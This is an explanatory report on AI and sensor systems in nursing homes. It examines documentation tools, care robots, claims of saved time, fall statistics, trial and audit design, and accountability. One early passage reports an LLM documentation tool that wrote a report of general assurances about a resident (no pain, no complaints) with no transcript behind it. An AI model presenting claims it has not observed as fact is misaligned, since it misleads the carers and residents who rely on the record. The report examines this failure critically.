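With dictation, the nurse decides what is worth recording. A more ambitious tool selects what belongs in the notes from audio of the care itself. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes a 15-month project to design such a tool with 24 care workers and 19 residents of Austrian nursing homes. The team tried it on four staged conversations and then on 40 recordings of real care.

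Every summary contained something useful for the record, but also material that was inaccurate or didn't belong there. The language model sometimes made incorrect inferences. Real-world use also raised concerns about privacy and autonomy that hadn't come up earlier in the design process, and the system caused tension between care workers and residents. This is understandable, since a resident being helped to wash may not want a recorder in the room.

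*From Generic to Personalized* (Kletter and Koeszegi, 2026) explains one source of error in a version of the system that ran in one home for 22 weeks. The care worker wore the recorder on their clothing, so it picked up the worker clearly and the softly spoken resident badly, and the software often confused the two speakers. One care worker rated 12 reports and found their own personal details in six, sometimes mixed up with the resident's. On average, the two care workers who took part considered 76% of a report usable.

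The model wrote the most worrying report without a transcript, after the computer ran out of memory. The report gave general assurances, for example that the resident had no complaints, pain or change in mood. The care worker rated it 90% usable, above the 80% average for that worker's reports. The worker had been in the room and may have known that the statements were true. But anyone who later used the record to check for pain couldn't tell that the entry wasn't based on any observation.

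Light editing is a poor sign of quality. For half of the reports, care workers made no more than about 20 edits per 100 words, which could mean that the drafts were good or that tired people accepted them. Kletter and Koeszegi add that many of the care workers wrote German as a second language and may have hesitated to change polished text. They propose that the software occasionally ask a question about the visit before a worker approves a report. This would take up some of the saved time, but the time would probably be well spent.

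Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, though none can detect a resident's wince from sound alone. Buyers can ask for an error rate. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* reports a 2.51% rate of invented content for a dictation-based hospital system. A tool that interprets whole conversations could easily have a higher rate.

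### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has the best data on what happens to staffing when homes adopt new technology. Its government's definition of care robots includes many devices that few people would call robots. The most common type monitors whether a resident has left bed or fallen. Others help carers lift people or help residents move about.

In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed homes in 2020 and 2022. Homes that added robots tended to gain staff and keep them longer. The same researchers report in a Cato Institute brief that doubling the number of monitoring robots from an average of 7.7 was associated with about 1.2 more carers or nurses per home. The growth was mainly among non-regular workers, who have flexible contracts, fewer benefits and often part-time hours.

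Homes with more robots also restrained residents less and had fewer cases of pressure ulcers, which are sores caused by staying in one position too long. ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), a summary by another US think tank, reports drops of 26% in pressure ulcers, 7% in night-time falls and 3% in full-time care workers.

Mobility robots, which help residents with physical activities, were associated with more falls. The researchers suggest that frail residents can get into difficulty when new technology helps them move around more. The extra falls might also have happened on walks that residents would not otherwise have taken, in which case some residents might accept the risk. The number of falls alone can't show which explanation is right.

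Lee and his co-authors found that carers shifted effort toward "human touch" tasks as robots took over a larger share of other tasks. Most studies show less about where carers' time went. But these findings are all associations, and homes that buy robots usually differ from those that don't. In data from 2017, Eggleston and colleagues found that adopters were larger and more likely to have a human resources manager and to be trying to raise wages to keep staff, any of which could improve retention without robots.

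Following the same homes over time controls for differences between them that stay constant, such as location, but not for changes that happen at the same time. A new manager might buy sensors, retrain the night staff and stop using restraints in the same year, and the effects of all three changes would then appear to come from the sensors. The pandemic also began between the two surveys and may have affected adopters differently from other homes.

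### What subsidies reveal about cause

In their May 2026 paper, Eggleston and colleagues tried to get around this problem by using subsidies as an instrumental variable. From 2015, some Japanese prefectures paid part of the cost of care robots, typically half, up to about $1,000 per robot. If the prefectures that planned more subsidies were otherwise similar to the rest, the subsidies gave some homes a reason to adopt robots that was unrelated to how well the homes were run.

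The method divides the effect of subsidies on staffing by their effect on robot adoption. Suppose that generous subsidies make homes 10 percentage points more likely to have a robot, and that homes in prefectures with those subsidies have 2.8% more care workers. If the subsidies affected staffing only through robots, having a robot must increase care workers by 2.8% ÷ 0.10, or 28%. These inputs are invented, but the researchers did estimate increases of 28% in care workers and 39% in nurses for the 857 homes in their 2017 sample. Dividing by 0.10 also multiplies any error by ten, so if something else about those prefectures raised staffing by 1%, the estimate would be 10 percentage points too high.

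The researchers checked for such differences and found that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets. Even so, the 28% estimate is hard to take at face value, because the average home had 42 care workers and would have gained about 12 more, when it may have bought only a few sensors. A simple comparison gave 3% to 8% more staff. The researchers explain the gap by suggesting that homes which struggle to hire are more likely to buy robots, which hides part of the benefit in the simple comparison. This is plausible, but the direction of the result seems more reliable than its size.

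All the estimated growth was among non-regular staff, and the survey counted people, not hours. If a home replaces one carer who works 40 hours a week with two who work 18 each, it employs more people but provides four fewer hours of care a week. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on full-time-equivalent staffing may be neutral. With more part-time carers, residents could also be looked after by more people they don't know well.

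Managers of homes with robots were less likely to call retention a problem, which supports the case for efficiency, but the fall in actual turnover wasn't statistically significant. The 2017 data had no measure of residents' health or happiness. The title of the university's own summary, Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, therefore overstates the evidence on care quality.

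The paper also cites a government survey in which 42% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the devices reduced their psychological burden, and 32% said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. Fewer visits clearly save staff time and benefit residents who are asleep, but a resident who is awake and lonely may lose her only company for that hour.

### The work that sensors create

Savings also have to offset the work a new system adds. For *Caregivers’ Phase-Specific Roles in Integrating Digital Technologies in Chinese Nursing Homes* (2026), Chang and Wang spent six months studying two homes that were introducing bed, motion and wearable sensors with voice-activated alerts. They observed shifts and meetings and interviewed 30 carers.

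One carer spent two nights adjusting pressure mats for a resident with Parkinson's disease, whose tremors kept setting off false alarms. She expected to have to start again if the resident's medication changed. Another carer and a colleague divided up room checks and handwritten logs while the alarms were unreliable. They continued both after two weeks of stable operation because a real fall might not trigger an alarm, so they were using the sensors in addition to the checks the sensors were supposed to replace.

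Other work involved whole teams. Carers kept a shared spreadsheet of faults and fixes. Day staff wanted settings that prevented falls, while night staff wanted to protect sleep, and they argued for weeks before agreeing to use separate settings. In the rehabilitation area, the software misclassified stretching as falling, so staff linked its sensitivity to the therapy timetable. Junior carers did more of the manual checking, while experienced carers could more easily get procedures changed.

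Much of this work was good for residents, though an efficiency metric would count it as lost time. Carers decorated alarm pendants with beads and charms, and fewer residents stopped wearing them. They persuaded the engineers to replace harsh alarm tones with birdsong. When a team discussed whether the software's risk scores should influence care plans, one carer objected to letting a computer affect whether a resident got fewer visits, and the team kept the recommendations out of its care logs.

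Chang and Wang didn't time the extra work, so we can't subtract it from any savings. The two homes were also unusual, since the researchers found them through a sensor company, both served as national demonstration sites, and engineers were still developing the system. A more finished product might need less adjustment, but an ordinary home would probably have less help making adjustments. The researchers didn't systematically collect residents' views.

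### Savings that operators report

Press reports about the same industry are much simpler. *AI智能设备重构养老机构照护体系*, a June 2026 article in the Chinese business newspaper Economic Information Daily (经济参考报), describes a Beijing home where carers had spent nearly 30% of their time on paper records. After the home introduced mobile devices for record-keeping, efficiency reportedly rose by 40% and labour costs fell by 15%.

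The article doesn't explain how the home calculated these figures. If the whole 15% came from record-keeping, the home would have had to save about half the time that carers spent on records and stop paying for all of that time, leaving none of it for residents. If the cut came partly from somewhere else, such as lower pay or fewer checks, the software was not responsible for all of it.

Another home in the article saves about 100,000 yuan a year by using sensors instead of night patrols. Residents may sleep better without the patrols, or may wait longer for someone to notice that they are unwell. The article does not include outcomes for residents. It quotes a marketing director at a supplier of these systems, who admits that some devices raise frequent false alarms and create extra work.

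A press release published by Scoop is a little more specific about where the time went. The New Zealand operator Metlifecare tested an AI note-taking tool with 12 nurses for four months and reports that they spent noticeably less time on paperwork, which left more for residents, conversations with families and professional development. Those are good uses of the time, but the release doesn't give the amount spent on each, and the nurses may have overestimated the time saved, as nurses in Germany did.

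### When the data also measure carers

A system that records when residents receive help also records when carers give it. 经济参考报 describes how the Chinese city of Huzhou analyses care workers' workloads to plan rotas, and how one home there keeps a traceable record of every service. Managers could use such data to find an overloaded shift or investigate neglect. The records can also protect carers if a family wrongly accuses them of ignoring a call.

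People can easily misread the same log. Chang and Wang report that one family took a list of alerts as proof that staff were missing calls, and the carer learned to explain the context first. Another carer switched off a voice-activated alert because it made a resident uneasy, but worried that "someone would notice and ask". She put the resident's comfort ahead of the system's settings, which is what a home should want. If managers treated each switched-off alert as misconduct, carers would leave alerts on even when they made residents uneasy.

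Some care workers told Kletter and Koeszegi that they feared their employer would use recordings of their conversations to monitor them. The researchers had no such aim, but to help the model distinguish the worker from the resident, they had software build a profile of one care worker from earlier transcripts. The profile included the worker's family situation, a pet, and signs of a heavy workload and exhaustion. Adding it cut the number of passages about the worker from 15 to 10 across eight reports. An employer could use the same profile to offer the worker some rest or to decide against renewing their contract.

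A home can get most of the benefit of monitoring while limiting how the data is used. It can plan staffing from totals for a whole shift, let carers see their own data, and let them override an alert by giving a short reason. It can reserve individual records for investigating specific complaints and bar managers from ranking carers by speed. Staff should agree to these rules before the system is installed. In the German study, each home's employee representatives had to approve before managers asked nurses to take part, and a permanent monitoring system surely needs at least as much consent as observing two shifts did.

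### Where thirty minutes can go

Suppose a home has 48 residents and eight carers on an eight-hour day shift. Each carer spends an hour on notes, which leaves 70 minutes of care per resident. A new tool halves the time spent on notes, so each carer saves 30 minutes. Together they save four hours, or half of one carer's shift.

| What the home does with the time | Carers | Residents | Care minutes per resident |
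|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 8 | 48 | 70 |
| Gives it all to residents | 8 | 48 | 75 |
| Admits three more residents | 8 | 51 | 70 |
| Cuts half a carer | 7.5 | 48 | 70 |
| Cuts a whole carer | 7 | 48 | 65 |

The vendor could report a saving of roughly half an hour per carer in all four cases, but residents gain five minutes each in one case and lose five in another. The loss occurs because a manager who can't easily remove half a carer from a shift may remove a whole one.

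Admitting three more people could be justified, since they may badly need a place. Cutting half a carer's post could keep fees down. In both cases, though, each carer has more residents to look after, so two residents are more likely to need help at once. The home could instead let carers take the breaks they usually miss and leave on time. Care per resident would stay at 70 minutes, but the carers might be more patient and stay in the job longer.

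Whether the last row describes a harm or a success depends on why the home has only seven carers. If the home can't find an eighth at any wage it can afford, the row describes a success. Without the tool, seven carers would have only 60 minutes for each resident, so the tool gives each resident five more minutes.

### A rule for recording saved time

The person choosing the system can require the home to write down, before installation, where any saved time is meant to go. The home then records where it went, using one formula throughout:

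Care minutes per resident = (paid minutes − minutes on records − minutes on the system) / residents

"Minutes on the system" covers the work that vendors tend to leave out, such as correcting drafts, adjusting sensors and answering false alerts. If this work takes each of the eight carers ten minutes a shift, the most time each resident can get falls from 75 minutes to about 73.

An observer can time a few ordinary shifts before and after installation, as in the German study, but with time spent with residents as one of the categories. The invented home's record after three months might look like this:

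| Entry | Minutes per carer per shift |
|---|---|
| Saved on notes | 30 |
| Spent on the new system | −10 |
| **Net saving** | **20** |
| More time with residents | 8 |
| Breaks, and leaving on time | 5 |
| Extra residents or fewer paid hours | 0 |
| Unaccounted for | 7 |

The home can count eight minutes per carer as a direct gain for residents, which is 64 minutes a shift across all carers, or a little over one minute per resident. It can count the five minutes of breaks as a gain for staff, and for residents too if turnover later falls. It can't count the seven unexplained minutes as a gain for anyone. Small amounts of time scattered through a shift tend to be lost, so a manager who wants residents to benefit may have to schedule the time, for example by freeing one carer for an hour each afternoon.

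Paid care hours per resident are a good measure to track alongside any target for saved time, because they fall if the home uses the saved time to cut staff. The contract can bar the home from using the tool as a reason to reduce those hours unless it tells residents and families and records the money as a saving to the operator. The vendor's fee also shouldn't depend on reducing those hours.

A home that can't fill its posts needs an exception, and the fair comparison is with the hours it could have staffed. But a manager could keep a post vacant by quietly no longer advertising it, so the home should keep its job advertisements and the wages it offered with the record. Someone outside the home can then check whether it was still trying to hire.

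## Testing and auditing whether residents are better off

Few researchers have tried to find out whether an AI system has improved residents' lives. This takes much longer than checking a home's job advertisements, which an outsider can do in an afternoon.

### What the reviews found

*Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care* (The Lancet Healthy Longevity, 2022) reviewed 31 articles on robots and sensors. Eight of the robot studies measured residents' quality of life, but none of the sensor studies did. Only one article measured falls, and the wearable sensor it tested made no significant difference to them.

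Five of the eight quality-of-life studies had a comparison group. Two of those found a significant effect of the robot seal PARO. Quality of life improved in an Australian pilot with 18 residents, but got worse in a larger Spanish trial compared with residents who kept to their normal activities. The reviewers judged that most of the randomised trials had a high risk of bias, often because outcome data were missing.

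A New Zealand study in the same review shows why a comparison group is useful. After 12 weeks, staff ratings of residents' quality of life had risen by 1.8 points in the group with two types of robot and by 2.7 points in the group without robots. Residents' own ratings fell slightly in both groups, and none of the differences between the groups was significant. A home that asked only its staff, without a comparison group, would have credited the robots with an improvement.

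Newer reviews don't fill the gap. Mileski, Mendoza Torres and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Quality of Care*, a rapid review of 28 papers about nursing homes, conclude that AI is already producing measurable gains in safety. They don't count how many of the papers measured quality of life, but they note that few compared AI with standard practice on how safe residents felt. Of the 28 papers, eight are reviews, two are plans for studies that hadn't finished collecting data, and one describes a single patient. Another, on bacteria in residents' urine and wounds, doesn't appear to involve AI.

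The October 2026 review by Chen and colleagues is about buildings, so "assessment" there means checking their comfort and safety and planning renovations. It leaves the effects on residents' wellbeing to future studies.

### Tracing the 9% figure

One of the most concrete results in the rapid review comes from *Impact of an Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Enhanced Electronic Health Record* (Barrett, Allen and colleagues, 2025), which found a 9% lower rate of falls with major injury among long-stay residents in homes with AI-enhanced record systems. The study used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in homes without a product from the change in homes with it. For example, if the share of residents with serious falls fell from 4.0% to 3.4% in homes that bought the software, and from 4.0% to 3.7% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the software would be a reduction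 of 0.3 percentage points, not 0.6.

Comparing changes in homes that bought the software with changes in homes that didn't is much better than looking only at the buyers. But it assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and homes that buy software, like the Japanese homes that bought robots, may be making other changes too. Mileski and colleagues note that the study covered a single health system and only partly controlled for such differences.

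The product is apparently Clinical Advanced Insights, from the US software company MatrixCare. MatrixCare's *Falling forward* cites a peer-reviewed study with the same figure and kind of comparison, but describes the result as a 9% greater reduction "in falls", without mentioning major injury. That is a far bigger claim, since most falls don't cause major injury.

The effect on serious falls would be modest even if the software caused the entire reduction. In an average US home with 84 long-stay residents, about three have a recorded fall with major injury each year, so a 9% cut would prevent one such fall every three or four years. That may still be worth paying for if the software is cheap and takes little staff time.

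A bigger problem is that the homes probably reported the data themselves. The study's outcomes were quality measures, and at the time CMS calculated the one for serious falls from forms that homes filled in. Homes report only about 57% of the falls that put residents in hospital. If the homes with the software had gone from reporting 57% of these falls to 52%, their measured rate would have dropped by 9% even if just as many residents had been seriously hurt. The software could also have made reporting more complete, in which case its real benefit would be larger than 9%.

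The rapid review also attributes a 59% reduction in residents with depressive symptoms to AI-enhanced records. Few treatments for depression work that well, so it seems more likely that staff began filling in the form differently.

### The 84% cut at Hartland House

The case study that the Department of Health and Social Care links to in its guidance has a much more impressive result. Hartland House, a 31-bedroom home in north-west England, cut falls by 84% with Nobi smart lamps, which are ceiling lights with optical sensors. When a lamp detects a fall, it asks the resident whether she is all right, and it sends staff a message and an image if she calls for help or doesn't answer. The pilot began in eight bedrooms, according to TSA, the UK trade body for care technology. It ran for six months, according to Patient Safety Learning's *How an AI technology cut falls by 84% for Hartland House*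 (2024).

A before-and-after figure like this can't show what would have happened without the lamps. One reason falls might have dropped anyway is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. If 30 residents are all equally likely to fall, once every six months on average, then by chance about 11 of them will have no falls in a given six months, 11 will have one, six will have two, and two will have three or more. If a home puts lamps in the rooms of the eight who fell most, those residents will have had at least 18 falls between them. In the next six months they should have about eight, a drop of more than half, even if the lamps have no effect.

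Hartland House may not have chosen its rooms this way, but the numbers are consistent with it. The smallest whole numbers of falls that produce an 84% cut over two equal periods are 19 before and 3 after. If the figure refers to the eight pilot bedrooms over six months, the rooms averaged at least two falls each in that time. TSA also publishes an estimate that the lamps could prevent 1,381 falls a day across the UK's 600,000 care home beds, which is exactly the result of assuming one fall per bed per year and cutting it by 84%. Residents who fall four or five times a year have many more falls to prevent, so a result from their rooms can't simply be applied to every bed in the country.

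PruittHealth, a US care company with more than 180 locations, piloted MatrixCare's software for three months on residents selected because they had fallen more than once in 30 days. At one facility, their falls dropped to zero, according to Healthcare Innovation's *ML Tool Reduces Number of Falls at One Long-Term Care Facility*. But even someone who averages four falls a year has about a 37% chance of not falling in a given three months.

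The way people count falls can change too. THIIS's *NHS evaluation links AI-enabled lighting with fewer falls-related hospital admissions* reports that the lamps helped staff distinguish genuine falls from "controlled descents", in which a resident reaches the floor without falling. If staff used to record both as falls and now record only the genuine falls, the count goes down. According to MatrixCare, CMS widened its definition of a fall in January 2026 to include falls that someone interrupts, so a US home that installed a system that winter might instead record more falls afterwards.

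According to LeadingAge (2023), the local NHS board chose Hartland House because it had reported its falls diligently, so its starting figure is probably more reliable than most. The maker also says the lamps detect every fall. If so, they would pick up some that staff used to miss, and the real reduction in falls could be larger than the recorded one.

The board later paid for about 800 lamps in 80 homes, according to NHS Lancashire and South Cumbria ICB's *AI ceiling light reduces falls* (2026). Lancaster University evaluated the scheme, and falls went down by around 32%, according to Health Tech Digital's *Care homes cut falls and response times*. This is a large reduction, but well under half of the one at Hartland House. Residents at Hartland House had also waited unusually long for help after a fall. The average response time there fell from 57 minutes to under 2, compared with a drop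 from just over 11 minutes to under 3 in the wider scheme.

Lancaster University used data from the lamps, which the company supplied, questionnaires for managers and staff, and ambulance service records. The ambulance records, the most independent source, showed about 23% fewer call-outs. But staff who can see an image of what happened may decide not to call an ambulance, so call-outs can drop more than falls do. The lamps also can't count falls that happened before they were installed, so the baseline has to come from another source or from their first weeks in use. Working out how much of the 32% the lamps caused requires a comparison with similar homes without them over the same period.

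### Designing a sound trial

A trial can deal with most of these problems if the researchers plan it before anyone installs the system. They should first publish which outcome matters most, when they will measure it and how their analysis will handle residents who leave or die, so that no one can pick the best-looking result later. In a hospital study of AI cameras, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention*, monitored patients had 17 falls and a matched group had 20. Six of the 17 falls caused a significant injury, compared with four of the 20. Chance could easily explain both differences, but someone free to choose the outcome afterwards could truthfully report either a 21% lower rate of falls or a 40% higher rate of injuries.

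The comparison should usually be between homes, not between residents of the same home. Carers who hurry to answer one resident's alerts have less time for her neighbours, so the neighbours don't show what life would be like without the system. If every home wants the product, the researchers can stagger its introduction and decide the order by lottery:

| Months | Homes 1–4 | Homes 5–8 | Homes 9–12 |
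|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | No lamps | No lamps | No lamps |
| 7–12 | Lamps | No lamps | No lamps |
| 13–18 | Lamps | Lamps | No lamps |
| 19–24 | Lamps | Lamps | Lamps |

In months 7 to 18, homes with lamps and homes without them go through the same winter flu and staff shortages. The analysis still has to allow for changes over time, because most of the data with lamps come from later months. This design also requires homes to wait for lamps, which is awkward if a manager believes they prevent broken hips, though a vendor can rarely equip 12 homes in the same week anyway.

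The trial also needs to measure residents' welfare as well as its target outcome. For a fall-detection lamp, the welfare measures could be ASCOT-CH4 and how much residents still walk. The researchers should decide in advance how much worse these can get before the lamps count as a failure, and run the trial long enough to detect a slow loss of mobility.

Measuring welfare takes a lot of residents. ASCOT scores in Towers and colleagues' sample had a standard deviation of 0.17. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, a third of what Ruth would gain from her garden, a trial needs about 180 residents in each group if their scores are independent. They aren't, because residents of one home share the same staff and routines. The usual correction multiplies the number by

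1 + (residents per home − 1) × r

where r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between homes. With 40 residents per home and an r of 0.05, the correction is 2.95. The trial then needs about 530 residents, or 14 homes, in each group. Measuring everyone at the start as well would reduce the number somewhat. A single home trying eight lamps for six months can find out whether the lamps work and whether staff like them, but it has almost no chance of detecting a change of this size in residents' lives.

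Residents who can't speak for themselves are the easiest to leave out of a trial and often the most affected. Suppose 30 of 100 residents can answer a questionnaire, and their scores rise by 2 points. If the other 70 get worse by 1 point, the average resident is slightly worse off, but the questionnaire results would look like a clear success. Trained observers can rate everyone, and the researchers should publish the results for the two groups separately. Ideally the observers wouldn't know which homes have the system. That is difficult when the equipment is visible on the ceiling, but the observers can at least work for neither the home nor the vendor.

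### The serious falls missing from homes' records

Even a well-designed trial will mislead if homes don't record what happened. The best evidence of how much they leave out is HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), published in September of that year. The investigators compared homes' assessments with bills that hospitals had sent to Medicare. HHS OIG's *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026) outlines the method:

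1. They searched hospital claims from July 2022 to June 2023 for falls that had caused a major injury.
2. They used the dates of Minimum Data Set assessments to identify which of the patients were nursing home residents, and looked for people who had left the home on the day of the hospital admission or the day before.
3. They checked two items on the home's form, which cover whether the resident has fallen and how badly she was hurt.

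This method's strength is that the bill comes from the hospital, which has no stake in the nursing home's star rating. A major injury is also hard to overlook, since the form's definition includes broken bones, dislocated joints, bleeding around the brain and head injuries that affect consciousness.

The investigators found 42,864 such falls among 3.2 million residents, and 1,911 people died during the hospital stay that followed. Homes had failed to report 43% of the falls, or about 18,000. For-profit homes failed to report 45%, nonprofit homes 39% and government homes 33%. The unreported share ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC.

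Homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report a fall when one occurred. This is partly because unreported falls lower a home's published rate. If two homes each have 100 long-stay residents and five in each have a serious fall, a home that reports all five has a published rate of 5%, while a home that reports one has a rate of 1%. Under the 2023 scoring bands, the second home would get the maximum points for falls and the first would get close to the minimum, although their residents fell equally often. HHS OIG concludes that low published rates probably reflect missing reports more than safer homes. A family that chooses the home with the fewest reported falls may therefore be choosing the one that leaves the most falls unreported.

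Homes were more likely to leave falls unreported for men, younger residents and people on short stays. A risk model trained on the assessments would therefore tend to underestimate those groups' risk of falling, and testing it against the same assessments wouldn't reveal the error. It is also unclear how much a more accurate model would help, because homes had already identified risk factors before 98% of the falls.

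Earlier researchers matched hospital claims with assessments for 2011 to 2015, identified more than 150,000 major-injury falls, and found that homes had left out a similar share of them. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* extended the comparison to pressure ulcers. In 2023, HHS OIG found that agencies providing care in people's own homes had failed to accurately report 55% of major-injury falls.

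The 2025 report recommended that CMS make the fall data complete and consider similar fixes for other measures. CMS agreed with both recommendations, but HHS OIG still lists them as unimplemented. CMS has started a programme to validate assessments, and in November 2025 it released a new version of the falls measure that combines assessments with claims. The star ratings didn't use the new version as of March 2026, according to LeadingAge Minnesota's *The Future of the Falls with Major Injury Quality Measure* (2026).

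Hospital claims have limits too. They omit falls that never led to a hospital admission, so a home that avoided sending injured residents to hospital would look better under this check. They also don't show whether a fall went unreported because a manager hid it or because a nurse misunderstood the form. And they include an average of only about three serious falls per home in the year, too few to tell much about any one home. A home with one serious fall, for instance, has a reporting rate of either 0% or 100%.

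### Auditing a system already in use

Most homes won't take part in a trial, and many already have AI systems running. They can still ask someone independent to carry out an audit, which has six parts:

1. **Read the objective and thresholds.** The auditor asks what the model learned to predict, what threshold applies to each resident, what standing instructions any language model has, and what the vendor's fee depends on. If nobody at the home knows the threshold, nobody there chose it.
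2. **Compare the home's records with an independent source.** For falls, this could be hospital admissions or ambulance call-outs. For medicines, it could be what the pharmacy supplied.
3. **Observe residents.** The auditor picks the times, including nights and weekends, because homes tend to improve for an inspection and then slip back. For a bed sensor, the thing to watch is what a carer does after an alert. She might help the resident to the toilet or tell her to lie down again.
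4. **Interview residents and their families.** This should happen without staff in the room, and as a conversation for anyone who can't manage a questionnaire. The auditor should include people who have asked to turn the system off.
5. **Examine overrides.** The auditor takes a sample of the occasions when staff rejected the software's advice, and another of those when they accepted it, and finds out what happened to the resident next. A low override rate, like light editing of a drafted note, doesn't show that the software is right.
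6. **Check for drift after updates.** Drift is a gradual or sudden change in how a system behaves. The home can keep recordings of, say, 200 nights on which it knows who got up, and run them through each new version.

When no outside source exists, staff's own notes are the next best source. Graham, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of Minimum Data Set Fall Assessments in Long-Term Care Residents*, wrote software that searches clinical notes for falls and applied it to 114 long-term care facilities for US veterans. When they checked its results by hand for 200 patients, 99% of the falls it had flagged were real. This kind of search can find a fall that a nurse described in the notes but nobody copied onto the official form, though it can't find one that nobody wrote down. If the home uses AI to write its notes, the auditor also has to check whether the AI leaves falls out.

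Comparing two incomplete sources can give an estimate of the falls that neither recorded. Suppose a home's log lists 20 falls, its ceiling lamps detected 15, and 12 appear in both. The log contains 12 of the lamps' 15 falls, or 80%. If it contains 80% of all falls, there were 25 in total. The two sources list only 23 different falls, so about two are missing from both. This estimate assumes that the log is as likely to include a fall the lamps missed as one they detected. Falls in a bathroom with no lamp, where staff rarely look, would break that assumption, and the true total would then be higher.

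The number of alerts is a useful early warning of drift. At threshold B, the invented home with 20 bed sensors gets about 46 alerts a week. If alerts happen independently, the weekly number will usually fall between about 32 and 60 by chance alone. A week with 25 alerts just after an update is therefore a reason to call the vendor, even if staff welcome having fewer alerts. The home should also repeat the check when several residents move in or out. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend tracking false alarms per day, staff workload and the time a system takes to recover from a fault. All of these can get worse while accuracy on the vendor's test data stays the same.

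### How many records to check

An auditor can't examine everything, but a small random sample can reveal a common problem. Suppose a noise monitor labels residents "settled" when they are quiet, and the auditor wants to know whether some of them are in pain that nobody has treated. If a share p of the settled records hide untreated pain, the probability that n random records include at least one case is

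1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of records show a problem, the chance that 30 randomly chosen records are all fine is 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%. An auditor who checks 30 records has a 95.8% chance of finding at least one problem.

| Share of settled records that hide untreated pain | Chance that 30 records include a case | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 78.5% | 59 |
| 2% | 45.5% | 149 |
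| 1% | 26.0% | 299 |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every case, which is optimistic for residents who can't describe their pain. If the true share is 10%, an auditor who recognises only half of the cases has a 78.5% chance of finding at least one, the same chance a perfect auditor would have if the share were 5%. An auditor can't tell from last month's record whether someone was in pain at the time, so it is better to choose from residents the monitor currently labels settled and assess each of them within the hour.

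The sample must be random, and the auditor should draw it, not the manager. It should cover many residents and several weeks, because thirty records from the same three people provide an amount of evidence closer to three independent records than to thirty.

If an auditor samples 30 residents and finds none in pain, the share of all residents in pain could still be as high as about 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If one of the 30 is in pain, the share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 17%. The auditor should then take a larger sample to find out how common the problem is, but the resident in pain needs treatment straight away.

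## Deciding who answers for the result

An auditor who finds a resident in untreated pain can call a nurse straight away. It takes longer to work out who should have prevented it, because several people and companies may have contributed to it while following their own rules.

Suppose Ruth slips in her bathroom one evening, cracks her hip, gets herself back to bed and forgets the fall. Moving hurts, so she lies still and quiet, and the noise monitor in her room labels her "settled". The home no longer has staff check on settled residents at night. Each morning the software's summary lists a good night's sleep, so the day staff attribute her stiff walk to age. On the fifth morning she screams when a carer helps her out of bed.

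### How responsibility gets lost

| Party | Contribution to the harm | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Labelled quiet residents "settled" | It warned in the manual that the monitor doesn't detect pain |
| Operator | Bought the monitor to replace night checks in all its homes | It left the details to each manager |
| Manager | Kept the factory settings and cut one carer from the night rota | The operator chose the product and set the budget |
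| Care worker | Didn't look in on Ruth | The procedure was to visit only residents who weren't settled |
| Regulator | Hadn't inspected the home since the monitor arrived | It regulates care and doesn't approve products |

Each defence is at least partly true. But the developer's warning helps only if somebody else looks for pain, and the operator bought the monitor so that staff could check on residents less often. Nobody had the job of finding out whether quiet residents were comfortable.

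In England the main responsibility lies with the provider, the company or person registered to run the home. *AI in Adult Social Care*, published by VODG, an association of voluntary organisations that support disabled people, summarises the regulator's position that providers remain accountable for decisions about the people they care for, whether or not they used an AI tool.

SSSC's *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026), from Scotland's regulator of the care workforce, gives care workers a similar message: "AI is not responsible for your actions and decisions, you are". That would be fair to a carer who saw Ruth wince and did nothing, but the night carer on Ruth's corridor never saw her.

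Eichler (2026) reports on a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. The institute interviewed 39 social workers from 17 English and Scottish councils. They had no clear consensus on when AI tools were appropriate in their legal duties, and they differed widely over who was responsible for checking accuracy. The researchers warned that social workers may carry a disproportionate share of the risk when AI makes errors. Night care assistants have less training and influence than social workers, so they are probably even more exposed to that risk.

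*The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care* (Institute for Ethics in AI, 2025), a white paper from a University of Oxford project, treats responsibility as shared among government, developers and users. This is realistic, but people who share a responsibility can easily wait for each other to act. Curry, Oung and colleagues (2026), in *Governance in social care*, describe this problem across English social care, where many public bodies and private providers have responsibilities and nobody oversees the whole system.

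One way to divide responsibility is to ask who could most easily have prevented the harm. The developer could have used the label "quiet". The operator could have required a daily pain check before it let homes drop night visits, so it bears the largest share of responsibility. The manager could have noticed that no one had replaced the visits, and an inspector could have asked about it. The carer could have done little except report that she no longer saw sleeping residents.

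### When human review works

Most guidance relies on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In its September 2026 guidance for adult social care, the Department of Health and Social Care says a member of staff must review any care plan AI helped to create. Review works well when there isn't much to check and the reviewer has information the software lacks. A nurse who has known Ruth for a year can read her draft care plan in 20 minutes and see that it leaves out the garden.

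Night monitoring is much harder to review. Suppose one carer looks after 24 residents and the monitor updates each resident's label once an hour, producing 240 labels over a ten-hour night. If she spent two minutes checking each label in person, it would take her eight hours, and she would be doing more rounds than the monitor replaced.

The carer may also lack information. Her screen shows a green label but doesn't give her the sound it is based on, and nobody may have told her that "settled" only means quiet. The department's guidance is unhelpful here because it describes AI sensor systems as having the "capability to think independently", much like a human. A carer who believed that would see less reason to check.

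She may also lack authority. If she suspects that Ruth is in pain, she has to persuade a nurse who can see the same green label, and an agency worker on her first night may not insist.

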